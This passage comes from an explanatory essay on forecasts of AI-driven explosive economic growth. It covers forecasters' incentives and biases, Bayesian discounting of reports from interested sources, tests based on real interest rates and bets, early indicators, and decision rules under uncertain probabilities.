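The review appeared in 2023, before Mechanize existed, so readers have little reason to treat it as marketing for the company. Besiroglu and Erdil may have founded Mechanize because they believed their own review. Their commercial interest matters more for what they have published since. In *AGI is still 30 years away*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Erdil said he did not expect AI to be able to do all remote work until around 2045, and Besiroglu gave a date about five years earlier. Founders trying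 to excite investors would normally choose earlier dates, but distant dates for full automation are compatible with high demand for training data now, and both men still expected explosive growth afterwards. Patel disclosed that he had invested in Mechanize.

The heads of the largest AI companies have a more direct incentive, because they need investors to pay for chips and data centres. Karger and colleagues quote Sam Altman of OpenAI, who predicts that "whole classes of jobs" will disappear while AI creates unprecedented wealth, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who suggests that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within five years. Such warnings make a company's products sound powerful, but they could also attract regulators and alarm the public, so it isn't clear whether commercial interest would lead a company to exaggerate AI's effects or play them down. Jamie Dimon, who runs the bank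 JPMorgan Chase and does not sell AI models, also says that AI will eliminate jobs. None of the three statements gives a growth rate, so even if they are sincere, they are very weak evidence about explosive growth.

*How fast is AI going to develop?*, from the investment newsletter Klement on Investing, attributes the AI experts' higher growth forecasts in the Karger survey partly to "talking your own book", which means promoting what one has invested in. The survey gives this explanation only limited support. AI experts and economists gave the same median forecast for growth up to 2029, the period that matters most to anyone raising money now. For the late 2040s under rapid AI progress, the median was 5.3% among AI experts and 3.5% among economists. But nearly half of the AI experts worked on policy rather than at AI companies, and members of the public, few of whom work in AI, gave a median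 of 4.5%. The public's forecast also contradicts the newsletter's claim that only industry insiders expected growth above 4%.

People who already think AI will transform the economy are more likely to take a job at an AI company, so the survey can't show how much working there changes their views. A better test would be to collect people's forecasts before they join and again a few years later, and compare the changes with those of similar people who took other jobs.

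### Why forecasters herd or exaggerate

Forecasters of ordinary growth deserve the same scrutiny. An academic economist who predicts 30% growth risks looking foolish to colleagues now and may have to wait decades to be proved right. Bank forecasters mostly serve clients who want to know about the next few quarters. Government forecasters must produce one central projection for a budget, and their mandate rarely covers unlikely events in the 2070s.

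In *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting* (2006), Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen modelled how incentives can distort forecasts in opposite directions. Forecasters who want to seem well informed have a reason to stay close to what everyone expects, because an unusual forecast is more likely to be wrong and make them look incompetent. This is one cause of herding. But in a contest where only the winner gets a prize, forecasters do better by exaggerating how much they differ from the rest.

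This second incentive can make forecasters who agree seem to disagree. For example, ten forecasters all give next year's growth a 60% chance of being 2%, a 30% chance of being 3% and a 10% chance of being 5%. Those who name the correct figure share $100,000. If all ten say 2%, each can expect $6,000, but anyone who switches to 5% has a 10% chance of winning the whole prize and can expect $10,000. They stop switching when six say 2%, three say 3% and one says 5%, since each can then expect $10,000.

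David Laster, Paul Bennett and In Sun Geoum (1999) tested a model of this kind in *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, using twenty years of US growth forecasts. The average forecast was more accurate than almost every forecaster, yet many forecasters regularly differed from it by a lot. The size of the difference depended on the industry they worked in, as the model predicts if publicity is worth more to some employers than to others. In the same way, a little-known research group may gain more from a startling growth forecast than a central bank would.

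Official forecasts can also be too optimistic. Jeffrey Frankel (2011), in *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications*, studied 33 countries and found that governments' growth forecasts were too high by an average of 0.4 percentage points one year ahead, 1.1 points two years ahead and 1.8 points three years ahead. Governments benefit from such errors because higher expected growth means higher expected tax revenue, which makes spending plans look affordable.

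A bias of 1.8 percentage points is serious in a budget but tiny compared with the gap between 3% and 30% growth. Herding could matter more for the probability of explosive growth than for a central forecast. If someone privately estimates 15% but publishes 5% to avoid standing out, the published figure is a third of what they believe.

### How honest studies can give a biased picture

Interests can affect the evidence without anyone lying, because they can influence which questions researchers choose. Davidson asked whether explosive growth could be ruled out, while Acemoglu asked what tools like those of 2023 would do over ten years. Both questions are reasonable, but a reader who sees only one answer will get a very different impression depending on which one it is.

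Organisations can also influence conclusions through hiring, without telling staff what to conclude. A group might hire people who are already excited or worried about AI, and an economics department might hire people who have spent their careers studying steady growth.

Selective publication is easier to quantify. Suppose a funder commissions four honest studies. If the case for explosive growth is strong, each has a 44% chance of supporting it, and if the case is weak, each has a 20% chance. A single study announced in advance would be fairly informative, because a supportive result is 2.2 times as likely when the case is strong. But if the funder publishes one supportive study whenever it gets any and hides the rest, the chance that a supportive study appears is

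1 − 0.56⁴ = 0.90 if the case is strong

1 − 0.80⁴ = 0.59 if the case is weak

The published study is now only about 1.5 times as likely when the case is strong, even though its authors did nothing wrong.

### A worked discount

Rounding the second figure to 0.6 gives a simple way to discount a report from an interested source. Suppose that, before seeing the report, a reader thinks there is a 15% chance the case for explosive growth is strong, which means odds of 0.15 ÷ 0.85, or 0.176. The report's appearance multiplies those odds by 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5, giving 0.265, or a probability of about 21%.

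In the table, the chance of a supportive report is always 0.9 when the case is strong, but varies when the case is weak.

| Chance of a supportive report if the case is weak | Odds multiplied by | New probability, starting from 15% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 15% |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 21% |
| 0.3 | 3 | 35% |
| 0.1 | 9 | 61% |

The top row describes a funder that would produce the same report whatever the facts were. Such a report provides no evidence, so the reader stays at 15%. Even complete distrust of the funder is no reason to go below 15%, though people often treat an interested party's support for a claim as evidence against it.

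The reader would learn more if no supportive report appeared. The chance of that is 10% when the case is strong and 40% when it is weak, so the probability would fall from 15% to about 4%. The reader also learns more when a source publishes something against its own interests. A report from an AI company would deserve more attention if it found little prospect of faster growth than if it found a lot.

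These are probabilities that the case is strong, not that explosive growth will happen. If the chance of explosive growth is 50% when the case is strong and 5% when it is weak, the report raises the overall chance only from about 12% to 14%.

The same calculation applies to forecasts of ordinary growth. Suppose a bank would publish such a forecast with a probability of 0.99 if the case for explosive growth were weak and 0.95 if it were strong. One more such forecast would lower the reader's probability of explosive growth only from 15% to about 14.5%. Routine forecasts are weak evidence against explosive growth, just as a committed advocate's report is weak evidence for it, because both would probably have appeared whether the case was strong or weak.

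The hardest input to estimate is the chance that a supportive report would appear even if the case were weak. A funder's record provides some evidence. Open Philanthropy paid for a survey whose results were unhelpful to the case for explosive growth, which suggests that its support does not guarantee a favourable result. But a handful of studies is too few to tell whether the chance is 0.6 or 0.3, and the table shows that lowering it from 0.6 to 0.3 raises the answer from 21% to 35%.

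### Reading the argument

The discount is for somebody who knows only that a report exists and which side it supports. A person who reads the report can instead estimate how much more likely an argument of this quality is if the case is strong than if it is weak. If it is four times as likely, the probability rises from 15% to 41%. If the reader finds that a crucial step assumes its own conclusion, and decides that such a poor argument is half as likely if the case is strong as if it is weak, the probability falls from 15% to 8%. These ratios replace the 1.5 and should not be multiplied by it, because they already account for the report's existence.

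Anyone who knows the algebra can check Erdil and Besiroglu's proof that growth accelerates when r + d is greater than 1, so readers don't have to take it on trust. Their estimate that regulation has a 10% to 33% chance of preventing explosive growth is a personal judgement, so readers have more reason to consider who made it. Omissions are also hard to notice, so even a reader who finds every step of an argument convincing should consider whether someone with the opposite interest would have included another objection.

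It is a mistake to reject a claim because of who paid for it, since the funding is not a flaw in the argument. It is also hard to do this consistently. Someone who ignores Davidson's report because Open Philanthropy published it would also have to ignore the Karger survey, which is among the best evidence that economists do not expect explosive growth.

### Safeguards and their limits

Open Philanthropy published outside reviews of Davidson's report, including one in which Benjamin Jones called 30% growth very unlikely. This is one of the better safeguards because readers can see a qualified critic's objections alongside the argument. It would be stronger if someone other than the publisher chose the reviewers.

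Disclosing an interest takes little effort, but it helps only if it comes early enough. Sarma and colleagues describe the case of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI developed with money from OpenAI. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed problems did not know about this arrangement, which became public only on the day that OpenAI announced how well its o3 model had performed. This shows that OpenAI had an interest in the test, but not that it cheated. The evidence against Meta is stronger, because it entered a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in a public ranking that differed substantially from the version it released. Such cases matter for growth forecasts because test results influence people's estimates of when AI will be able to replace workers.

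Readers must also judge how much a disclosed interest matters. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. RAND paid for their review with its own income and philanthropic gifts, and states that donors have no influence on its findings. But language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic drafted most of the review, which is about the technology those companies sell. Nothing suggests that using these models biased the review, but readers know to consider the possibility only because RAND disclosed how it produced the review.

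Open models let critics replace an author's judgements with their own, so they can argue about specific numbers instead of anyone's motives. For example, a sceptic who accepts Davidson's probability tree but thinks virtual workers have only a 10% chance of causing explosive growth, instead of 60%, can see that the total probability falls from 28% to about 6%.

Advance registration, in which researchers announce a study before they know its result, is the most direct remedy for selective publication. In the example with four studies, suppose that only one supported explosive growth. A reader who saw only that study would raise their estimate from 15% to about 21%, while a reader who knew about all four would lower it to about 12%, because one success in four is more likely when the case is weak. Registration works well for surveys and experiments but less well for theoretical papers, because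 theorists can try a dozen models in private before they announce anything.

Scoring rules encourage honest forecasts only if forecasters would lose more from a worse score than they could gain by exaggerating. Under the squared penalty, someone who believes the probability is 25% but reports 50% raises their expected penalty by 0.0625. If a full point is worth $1,000, exaggerating costs them $62.50 on average, which won't deter someone who could earn $10,000 in speaking fees from the higher forecast.

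Funders can also pay for criticism of their views. Open Philanthropy's essay contest prompted Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's ten-step estimate, which was far below the judges' range. A contest like this brings out objections that staff may be reluctant to raise, although the funder still decides which essays win.

Sarma and colleagues emphasise independent validation more than any other safeguard. They report that influential forecasting models usually come from one person or team, and that nobody has systematically tried to reproduce the results, find coding errors or test other assumptions. Cotra's model received thoughtful criticism, but few researchers have built competing models. Sarma and colleagues recommend that outsiders replicate such models, vary the main inputs and document where the assumptions differ. They also want "red teams" to look for situations where the forecasts would fail,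 as intelligence agencies do with their own analysis. To keep this work independent, they would spread it across universities, governments and non-profit organisations.

These proposals should reduce errors, but they cost money, and relatively few funders are interested in the subject. A team that replicated Cotra's model with a grant from Open Philanthropy would still depend on the organisation that published Davidson's report. Several funders with different interests would be better than one, even if none of them is neutral.

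### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast can also influence the event it describes. According to Sarma and colleagues, optimistic AI forecasts attract money and talent, which may speed up development, and pessimistic ones may slow it by discouraging investment. Their main example is Moore's law, which began as Gordon Moore's observation about progress in computer chips. The semiconductor industry later built its planning around the trend, and companies knew they would fall behind if they didn't match it. Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

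Such feedback complicates the idea of an accurate forecast. Suppose explosive growth would have a 15% chance if nobody published a forecast, and that investors respond to published forecasts in such a way that

actual chance = 15% + 0.4 × published chance

A published forecast of 50% would raise the actual chance to 35%, so it would still be too high. Only a forecast of 25% would remain accurate after publication. An alarming forecast could also lower the chance by leading governments to restrict AI. A single report is unlikely to have an effect nearly as large as 0.4, but a belief shared by investors and governments might.

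This feedback also makes it harder to infer people's motives from their estimates. A founder who wants investment and a campaigner who wants strict regulation could both benefit from a high estimate, while an AI company that fears regulation might prefer a low one. Sarma and colleagues note that researchers at AI companies have an incentive to emphasise how much AI already speeds up their work, but that the companies may be reluctant to publish such figures because they fear the regulatory consequences.

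## Checking the estimate against markets, bets and new data

The prices investors pay are a useful check on published forecasts, because investors lose money when they misjudge the future, while forecasters lose little if their estimates for 2100 are wrong. New statistics on growth and AI are another check, though a slow one.

### The interest-rate test

*AGI and the EMH* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) proposed checking long-term real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates for signs that investors expect AI to cause explosive growth or human extinction. (EMH stands for efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect what investors know.) People who expect to be much richer in twenty years have less reason to save today and more reason to borrow, and people who expect to be dead by then have no reason to save for that time. Either belief reduces the supply of savings, so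 borrowers must offer higher rates. Share prices are harder to interpret because extinction would make shares worthless, while faster growth would raise both future profits and the rate at which investors discount them.

Their longer paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), starts from a standard equation called the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + g/σ

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the growth of consumption per person. The term ρ (rho) measures how much people discount the future, including the chance that they won't live to see it. In this equation σ measures how willing people are to shift consumption between years when interest rates change, and is unrelated to substitution between tasks. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 1% gives a real rate of 2%, and growth of 30% gives 31%.

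Chow and colleagues tested the link between growth and interest rates using yields on inflation-linked bonds and surveys of professional forecasters in up to 89 countries. When expected growth rose by one percentage point, real rates rose by 0.2 to 1 points, averaging about 0.5. At that average, 30% growth would still imply a real rate of about 17%. But changes in expected growth explained at most a tenth of the variation in rate changes, and forecasters didn't expect growth anywhere near 30% in any country in the data.

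Evidence from individuals suggests that people invest less in the future when they expect to die sooner. When a new AIDS treatment in Malawi lengthened lives, people saved more. Americans who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

In 2023, real rates on 30- to 50-year bonds were low. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly wrong about it.

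### What a one-in-four chance would do to yields

The 31% applies to people who are certain that explosive growth is about to begin. Someone who gives it a 25% chance should expect a much smaller effect.

Take a bond that makes a single payment in thirty years. With σ at 1, a dollar is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much, so the payment is worth little to people who have become very rich. Suppose there are two possible futures. In the ordinary one, consumption per person grows by 1% a year throughout. In the explosive one, it grows by 1% for twenty years and then by 30% for ten. Averaging the value of the payment over both futures gives these yields:

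| Chance of the explosive future | 30-year real yield |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 2.3% |
| 25% | 2.9% |
| 50% | 4.1% |
| 90% | 8.2% |
| 100% | 11.0% |

A 25% chance of explosive growth raises the yield on a thirty-year bond by less than one percentage point. At worst, the bond's payment would be worth nothing if explosive growth happened, so a 25% chance of it would lower the bond's price by a quarter. Spread over thirty years, that is just under one percentage point a year. The same limit applies to a 25% chance of extinction.

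The effect is smaller still for a forecaster who gives explosive growth a 25% chance by 2100, because much of that probability falls after 2056, when today's 30-year bonds mature. If 8 of the 25 percentage points fall before then, the yield rises by at most 0.3 percentage points. If low yields persuaded this forecaster to halve those 8 points, the estimate for the century would drop only from 25% to about 22%.

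Low real rates are therefore good evidence that investors don't confidently expect an explosion within a few decades, but weak evidence about anything else. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), a podcast interview, Halperin says he thinks the test rules out extreme growth soon, but that even 5% growth, which would be astounding for the United States, would be hard to detect in interest rates.

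### Objections to the test

Perhaps the few people who expect explosive growth have too little money to move the price of US government debt. They could profit by betting against long-term inflation-linked bonds. If the 30-year real yield rose from 3.2% to 5%, a bond with a single payment at maturity would lose about 41% of its value. But they would have to pay the bond's yield while they waited for other investors to agree, which might take ten years.

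The size of the predicted effect also depends on preferences that economists can't measure well. Chow and colleagues say that economists usually put σ between 0.2 and 2. With 30% growth, the Ramsey rule then gives a real rate between 16% and 151%. Faster growth would not raise rates at all in two special cases, one where people care only about how much they consume relative to others, and one where new products keep appearing, so that an extra dollar is as desirable to the rich people of the future as it is today. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) likewise objects that economic growth "is not really one thing".

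Uncertainty pushes interest rates down, because people who fear a bad outcome save more. Wachter and Wachter model a future with substantial risk and expected long-term growth of about 7% a year. The risk-free interest rate rises by only about half a percentage point.

Inequality could make interest rates fall even as AI raises growth. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a paper in which AI raises growth from 2% to 11% while the risk-free rate falls to near zero. In models of this kind, households that own risky assets gain from AI, but the demand of other households sets the price of safe bonds. If those other households expect to lose from automation, they save more and drive rates down.

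There is some evidence that long-term bond yields fall around major AI releases. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) studied US bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Long-term yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. They fell mainly around releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected general AI sooner.

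In the simplest model, this would mean that good news about AI led investors to expect slower growth in consumption, or to think extreme outcomes such as extinction or the end of scarcity were less likely. Andrews and Farboodi also consider explanations in which expected growth rises. AI might shift income to wealthy people who save a lot, or improve the government's finances and so make its debt safer. They can't tell from their data which explanation is right.

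The result is surprising enough to treat with caution. If all thirty falls had been as large as 0.1 points and had lasted, they would have lowered yields by three percentage points. Yet the US 10-year real yield rose from 1.6% at the end of 2022 to 2.8% in November 2026, so the falls must have faded or been outweighed by other forces. Still, if nobody knows whether good news about AI raises or lowers yields, the level of yields is weak evidence about explosive growth.

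### Real rates in 2026

Real rates have risen a lot this year. Yields on TIPS, the US Treasury's inflation-linked bonds, measure real rates directly. In August, 30-year TIPS sold at a real yield of 2.973%, the highest at an auction of that maturity since October 2001 (Enna, 2026, *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%*). The same bond had sold at 2.473% in February. By 23 November, yields were 2.58% on five-year TIPS, 2.78% on ten-year and 3.19% on thirty-year (*US-Anleihen*, 2026). The ten-year yield was about one percentage point higher than a year earlier.

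The 10- and 30-year yields together imply a real rate of about 3.4% from 2036 to 2056. Under the Ramsey rule, with ρ at 1% and σ at 1, that corresponds to growth of 2.4% per person a year, which is far from explosive. The ten-year real yield was also much higher in January 2000, at 4.41%, when nobody was pricing in human-level AI, so its current level needn't reflect an expected AI boom.

There are other explanations for the rise. Enna blames the inflation that followed the war in Iran, along with heavy borrowing by the government and companies. Inflation alone doesn't explain the rise, because *Is It Real?* (Chinn, 2026) found that most of the increase in ten-year yields since late February was in real yields, and the inflation rate investors expect over thirty years has barely moved. Inflation could still have raised real yields by making investors expect the Federal Reserve to raise interest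 rates. In late November, they put the chance of a December increase at about 95%.

AI may be responsible for part of the borrowing. Halperin mentions a bond of about $27 billion that Meta issued, and thinks demand for data centres is probably already pushing up interest rates. That could happen even if nobody expects 30% growth, because companies need only expect good profits to invest in data centres.

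Rates also move too much from week to week to reveal a small probability. The ten-year real yield rose from 2.63% on 6 November to 2.92% on 16 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026). That rise of 0.29 percentage points is about the same as the largest effect that an 8% chance of explosive growth by 2056 could have on the 30-year yield.

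### Why bets on 2100 are uninformative

A bet seems to be a more direct check than a bond, because the two sides can write the definition of explosive growth into its terms. However, they have to wait a long time for the result.

Suppose a contract pays $100, adjusted for inflation, in 2100 if explosive growth has happened by then. Money invested at a real rate of 3.19% would grow about tenfold by that year. A buyer who thinks explosive growth has a 25% chance should therefore pay no more than about $2.45 for the contract, and a buyer who thinks it has a 10% chance should pay no more than $0.98. These prices differ by only $1.47, which fees could easily exceed. Most buyers will die before the contract pays, and few people will spend weeks studying growth models for such a small gain.

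The winnings may also be worth very little. Ten years of 30% growth would make people almost 14 times richer on average, so with σ at 1 an extra dollar would be worth about a fourteenth as much to them. Someone who gives explosive growth a 25% chance would normally need odds of at least three to one to bet on it, but would now need about 41 to one, which implies a probability of only 2.4%. A sceptic who gives it a 5% chance would take the other side at any odds up to about 262 to one, so the two could still agree on a bet. But the odds they agreed on would imply a probability between 0.4% and 2.4%, well below what either of them believes.

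One way round this problem is for the sceptic to pay first. Suppose the sceptic gives the believer $100 now, and the believer repays it with interest in 2036 unless explosive growth has happened by then. The believer can then use the money before any explosive growth. At a real interest rate of 2.78%, an ordinary loan would require a repayment of about $132. A believer who gives explosive growth a 10% chance by 2036 should agree to repay up to $146, and a sceptic who gives it a 1% chance should accept anything above $133. However, the believer might go bankrupt or refuse to pay, and a 10% chance of such a default would cancel the sceptic's expected gain even at $146.

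Users of platforms such as Metaculus forecast for points and reputation, so they don't have to tie up money. This works well for questions that close in a year or two. But users know they probably won't be around to see their score on a question about 2100, so they have little reason to do more than copy the current median. The most useful platform questions for this subject are therefore about nearer events, such as whether US growth will exceed 4% in any year before 2031. These forecasts can't settle the question about 2100, but they can show whether people who disagree about it also disagree about 2030.

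### A growth forecast with early dates

Jaime Sevilla and Yafah Edelman of Epoch AI made such a forecast in a 2025 podcast about the next fifteen years of AI. They expect growth to rise from about 2% a year to about 4% by 2030 and about 10% by 2034 or 2035, when they expect AI to be able to do all mental work as cheaply as people. They expect millions of robots to follow over the next three years. By 2040, Edelman says, "my forecasting fails". They describe the path they think is most likely, leaving aside political intervention, and they are very unsure of the dates. Edelman's 90% range for when all mental work will be automated runs from 2027 to the late 2040s.

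The step to 10% growth is easier to check than the rest. They estimate that people in the United States spend about 30% of their working time on tasks they could do remotely. In the weak-link formula with an elasticity of one half, automating 30% of tasks at no cost would double output if the displaced workers moved to other tasks. Spread over ten years, that adds about 7 percentage points to annual growth, so a total near 10% is plausible. But their rule of thumb is that automating 1% of tasks in a year adds about one point to growth. By that rule, the same automation would add only 3 points, bringing growth to about 5%.

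Their discussion of robots is rougher. If a robot costs $100,000, $100 billion buys a million of them and $10 trillion buys 100 million. One participant argues that it would be hard to build them that quickly, because the world makes about 100,000 cars a year. The real figure is in the tens of millions, so mass-producing robots looks more feasible than the comparison suggests.

The forecast can be checked against data within a few years, which is a rare advantage. The economists in the Karger survey expected US growth of 2.5% a year up to 2029, and data available by 2031 should show which forecast was closer.

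### A worked update

Suppose a forecaster starts at 25%, and world growth then averages less than 4% a year until 2035. How far should the estimate fall?

The answer depends on how likely such slow growth was in each case. Say it has a probability of 0.7 if explosive growth comes later this century, since the acceleration might start late, and 0.98 if explosive growth never comes. Then

(0.25 × 0.7) ÷ (0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.98) = 0.175 ÷ 0.91 = 19%

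Ten years of ordinary growth lower the estimate by only 6 percentage points. If growth averaged more than 4% instead, the same method would raise the estimate to 83%:

(0.25 × 0.3) ÷ (0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 0.02) = 0.075 ÷ 0.09 = 83%

That second result is much less reliable because it assumes that growth above 4% has only a 2% chance if no explosion is coming. If rapid catch-up in poor countries made that chance 10%, the probability of an explosion would be 50% after growth above 4% and still about 21% after slow growth.

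Forecasters also differ in how much they should learn from slow growth. The table changes only the 0.7.

| Chance of slow growth to 2035 if an explosion comes later | Estimate after slow growth, starting from 25% |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 24% |
| 0.7 | 19% |
| 0.2 | 6% |

The top row suits someone who expects growth to accelerate only after 2060. The bottom row is closer to Sevilla and Edelman's view, in which growth should already be fast by 2035. Forecasters should write down these probabilities before the data arrive, so that they aren't tempted to move from the bottom row to the top one after a slow decade and claim they expected it.

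A single year of slow growth should lower the estimate only slightly. If the evidence from ten slow years were spread evenly across them, the first year would lower it from 25% to 24.4%.

### Indicators that could settle more, sooner

Because growth figures are so uninformative, it's worth looking for measurements that the two sides expect to differ within a few years.

Productivity growth is a better test of the estimate than GDP growth. Building data centres adds to GDP whatever the AI inside them later achieves. Sevilla and Edelman think that by 2030 this spending might affect growth more visibly than the use of AI does. Productivity should rise strongly only if AI saves labour or improves products. The World Bank expects productivity to grow by about 0.8% a year worldwide this decade. Several years at 3% would be hard to explain without AI, although economists who expect slow adoption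 would not be surprised if such gains took until the 2040s.

The share of firms that use AI is much less helpful, because nearly everyone expects it to rise. An office that uses a chatbot to draft emails also counts as much as one that has automated its accounts department. The share of work that AI does without people would be a better measure, but estimates of it are very imprecise. Sevilla and Edelman guess that AI could automate between 0.1% and 10% of economically useful tasks.

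Investment reflects what AI companies and their lenders believe. According to Andrews and Farboodi, Wachter and Wachter reach their 7% by inferring expected growth from technology companies' capital spending and the industry's own forecasts, so the figure is partly a measure of the industry's optimism. Investment would be stronger evidence if revenue kept pace with it. Sevilla and Edelman put AI companies' revenue at tens of billions of dollars in 2025, tripling each year, and expect hundreds of billions a year by 2030.

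AI's contribution to AI research could give the earliest warning, because a self-sustaining loop would probably appear there before it affected the wider economy. The two most recent estimates are inconclusive. In Cunningham and colleagues' September 2026 calibration, AI does not yet speed up research enough to sustain the loop. A month later, Tadepalli found that the loop sustains itself in about half of his simulations.

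Tadepalli also calculates which measurement would most reduce uncertainty about whether the loop sustains itself. One of his inputs is how quickly the length of the software and research tasks that AI can complete is growing. According to the testing organisation METR, it has doubled every four to seven months, which is probably fast enough to sustain the loop. The main unknown is how quickly the computing power that AI systems need to do the same work is falling. Knowing that rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty, while knowing all the other inputs would remove 24%. AI companies have the relevant data, but each reports a different measure of how much AI speeds up its research, so outsiders can't easily compare them.

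Even a clear answer wouldn't settle whether AI will cause explosive growth, because Tadepalli's model doesn't cover shortages of computing power for training models or running experiments, and fast AI research doesn't necessarily lead to fast growth in the rest of the economy.

### What forecasters' mistakes about AI imply

Experts have repeatedly underestimated how fast AI would pass difficult tests. The clearest case is the gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems won years before AI experts or superforecasters had predicted. Andrews and Farboodi find a possible sign of the same underestimation on Metaculus, where even the model releases that pushed back the expected date of general AI on one question seem to have brought good news on others. This could mean that forecasters allow for too little progress, since good and bad surprises might otherwise balance.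 But release days could also bring mostly good surprises when forecasters are unbiased over the year as a whole, because a release is better news than another month without one.

The economic forecasts have hardly moved. In February 2026, economists on the LEAP panel gave the rapid scenario a 20% chance, twice the figure in the main Karger survey, but forecast only slightly faster growth under it (4.0%, compared with 3.5%). The two surveys questioned different groups at about the same time, so the comparison doesn't show whether individual economists changed their minds.

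The economists may be right to have changed their forecast so little. Test scores measure what AI can do, but growth depends on how quickly firms, customers and regulators let it do those things. A forecaster who badly misjudged how AI would do in mathematics competitions could still be right that hospitals take twenty years to reorganise. The small change is also consistent with the economists' own numbers. If rapid progress raises growth from 2.5% to 4.0%, making it 10 percentage points more likely should raise their overall forecast by only 0.15 points.

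On the other reading, they are failing to update. People who expected AI to improve slowly may also expect firms to adopt it slowly, because they think most things change slowly. If so, their mistakes about AI are a reason to doubt their growth forecasts too. If they believed that rapid progress would bring 30% growth, the same 10 points would have raised their overall forecast by almost 3 percentage points. Their overall forecast therefore depends heavily on the 4.0% figure, which no test result can confirm or refute because AI has not yet reached the abilities described in the rapid scenario.

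The first reading seems to better explain why the forecasts moved so little, but it doesn't make the 4.0% any more reliable. A fairer test of the economists' view of adoption would use jobs that AI can already do well and cheaply, such as some kinds of programming and customer service. If firms in those trades still take a decade to reorganise, that will be the first real evidence for the economists' view. If new companies staffed mostly by AI replace those firms within two or three years, economists should raise their growth forecasts for the rapid scenario, even if national growth is still 2.5%.

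## Deciding when the probability itself is in doubt

If a decision-maker would make the same choice whether the probability of explosive growth is 10% or 25%, they can act without settling which figure is right.

### The break-even test

Suppose a measure costs C now and prevents a loss of L if explosive growth comes. It is worth taking if the probability of explosive growth is greater than C/L.

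For example, a government might consider building a payment system that could support millions of people who lose their jobs within a year. Say the system costs $5 billion, and explosive growth would do $100 billion more harm without it. The break-even probability is 5%, so someone who puts the probability of explosive growth at 10% and someone who puts it at 25% should both want to build it. If the system cost $15 billion, the break-even probability would be 15%, and only the second person should want to build it.

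The government can use the same numbers to decide whether to pay for more forecasting. Suppose it expects a year of research to show that the right estimate is either 10% or 25%, with equal chances. If the system costs $5 billion, the government would build it either way, so the research is worth nothing for this decision. If the system costs $15 billion, building now has an expected gain of 0.175 × 100 − 15 = $2.5 billion. If the government waited for the research, it would build only if the answer was 25%, for an expected gain of $10 billion. There is a 50% chance of that answer, so waiting has an expected gain of $5 billion. The research is therefore worth up to $2.5 billion, less any cost of waiting.

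People who agree on the probability can still disagree about the value of research. Maria and Paul, two invented forecasters deciding whether to build the $15 billion system, both put the probability at 25%. Learning whether AI can run factories and building sites would move Maria's estimate to 45% or 5%. This is worth $5 billion to her because she would not build the system at 5%. It is worth nothing to Paul, because his estimate would move only to 27% or 23% and he would build the system either way.

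The test is easy to misuse. For a system that will last until 2056, the probability should cover only the years to 2056, and may be 8% for someone who says 25% for the century. L also depends on who bears the loss. If ten years of 30% growth made each dollar matter only a fourteenth as much to the victims, the break-even probability would rise from 5% to about 70%. This adjustment would not apply to people who had lost their jobs and owned no shares.

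### Four rules applied to the same choice

Suppose the government can only narrow the probability to between 2% and 50%, and its best single estimate is 25%. It can carry on as before, pay $14 billion for partial preparation that halves the harm, or pay $30 billion for full preparation that prevents it. The table shows total losses in billions of dollars, including the cost of preparing.

| Option | Loss if growth is ordinary | Loss if growth is explosive | Expected loss at 2% | At 25% | At 50% |
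|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 0 | 100 | 2 | 25 | 50 |
| Partial preparation | 14 | 64 | 15 | 26.5 | 39 |
| Full preparation | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

**Expected value.** Carrying on has the lowest expected loss at the best estimate of 25%. Partial preparation becomes better above 28% and full preparation above 32%, so a small revision to the estimate could change the decision. But a small error would add little to the expected loss. If the right probability were 30%, carrying on would lose only $1 billion more in expectation than partial preparation.

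**Best worst-case expected value.** Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler's *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989) analysed a rule that judges each option by its worst expected result anywhere in the range. The worst results here are 50, 39 and 30, so full preparation is best. Only the top of the range affects the choice. If the government lowered it from 50% to 25%, carrying on would be best.

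**Smallest maximum regret.** Regret is the gap between an option's expected loss and that of the best option at the same probability. Full preparation is $28 billion worse than carrying on at 2%, and carrying on is $20 billion worse than full preparation at 50%. Partial preparation is never more than $13 billion worse than the best option, so the government should choose it under this rule. Awkwardly, removing an option the government was not going to choose can reverse its decision. If full preparation were not available, the largest regrets would be $11 billion for carrying on and $13 billion for partial preparation, so the government should carry on.

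Researchers at RAND, the policy research organisation, developed **robust decision-making** for long-range planning. Analysts test each option under many combinations of assumptions, look for the conditions in which it fails to meet some standard, and then try to improve it. Suppose the government will accept an expected loss of up to $40 billion. Carrying on fails if the probability is above 40%, while the other two options pass at every probability in the range. If both kinds of preparation cost 50% more, full preparation fails everywhere and partial preparation fails only above 38%. If preparation costs stay the same but explosive growth would do $150 billion of harm, partial preparation fails above 35% and full preparation still passes.

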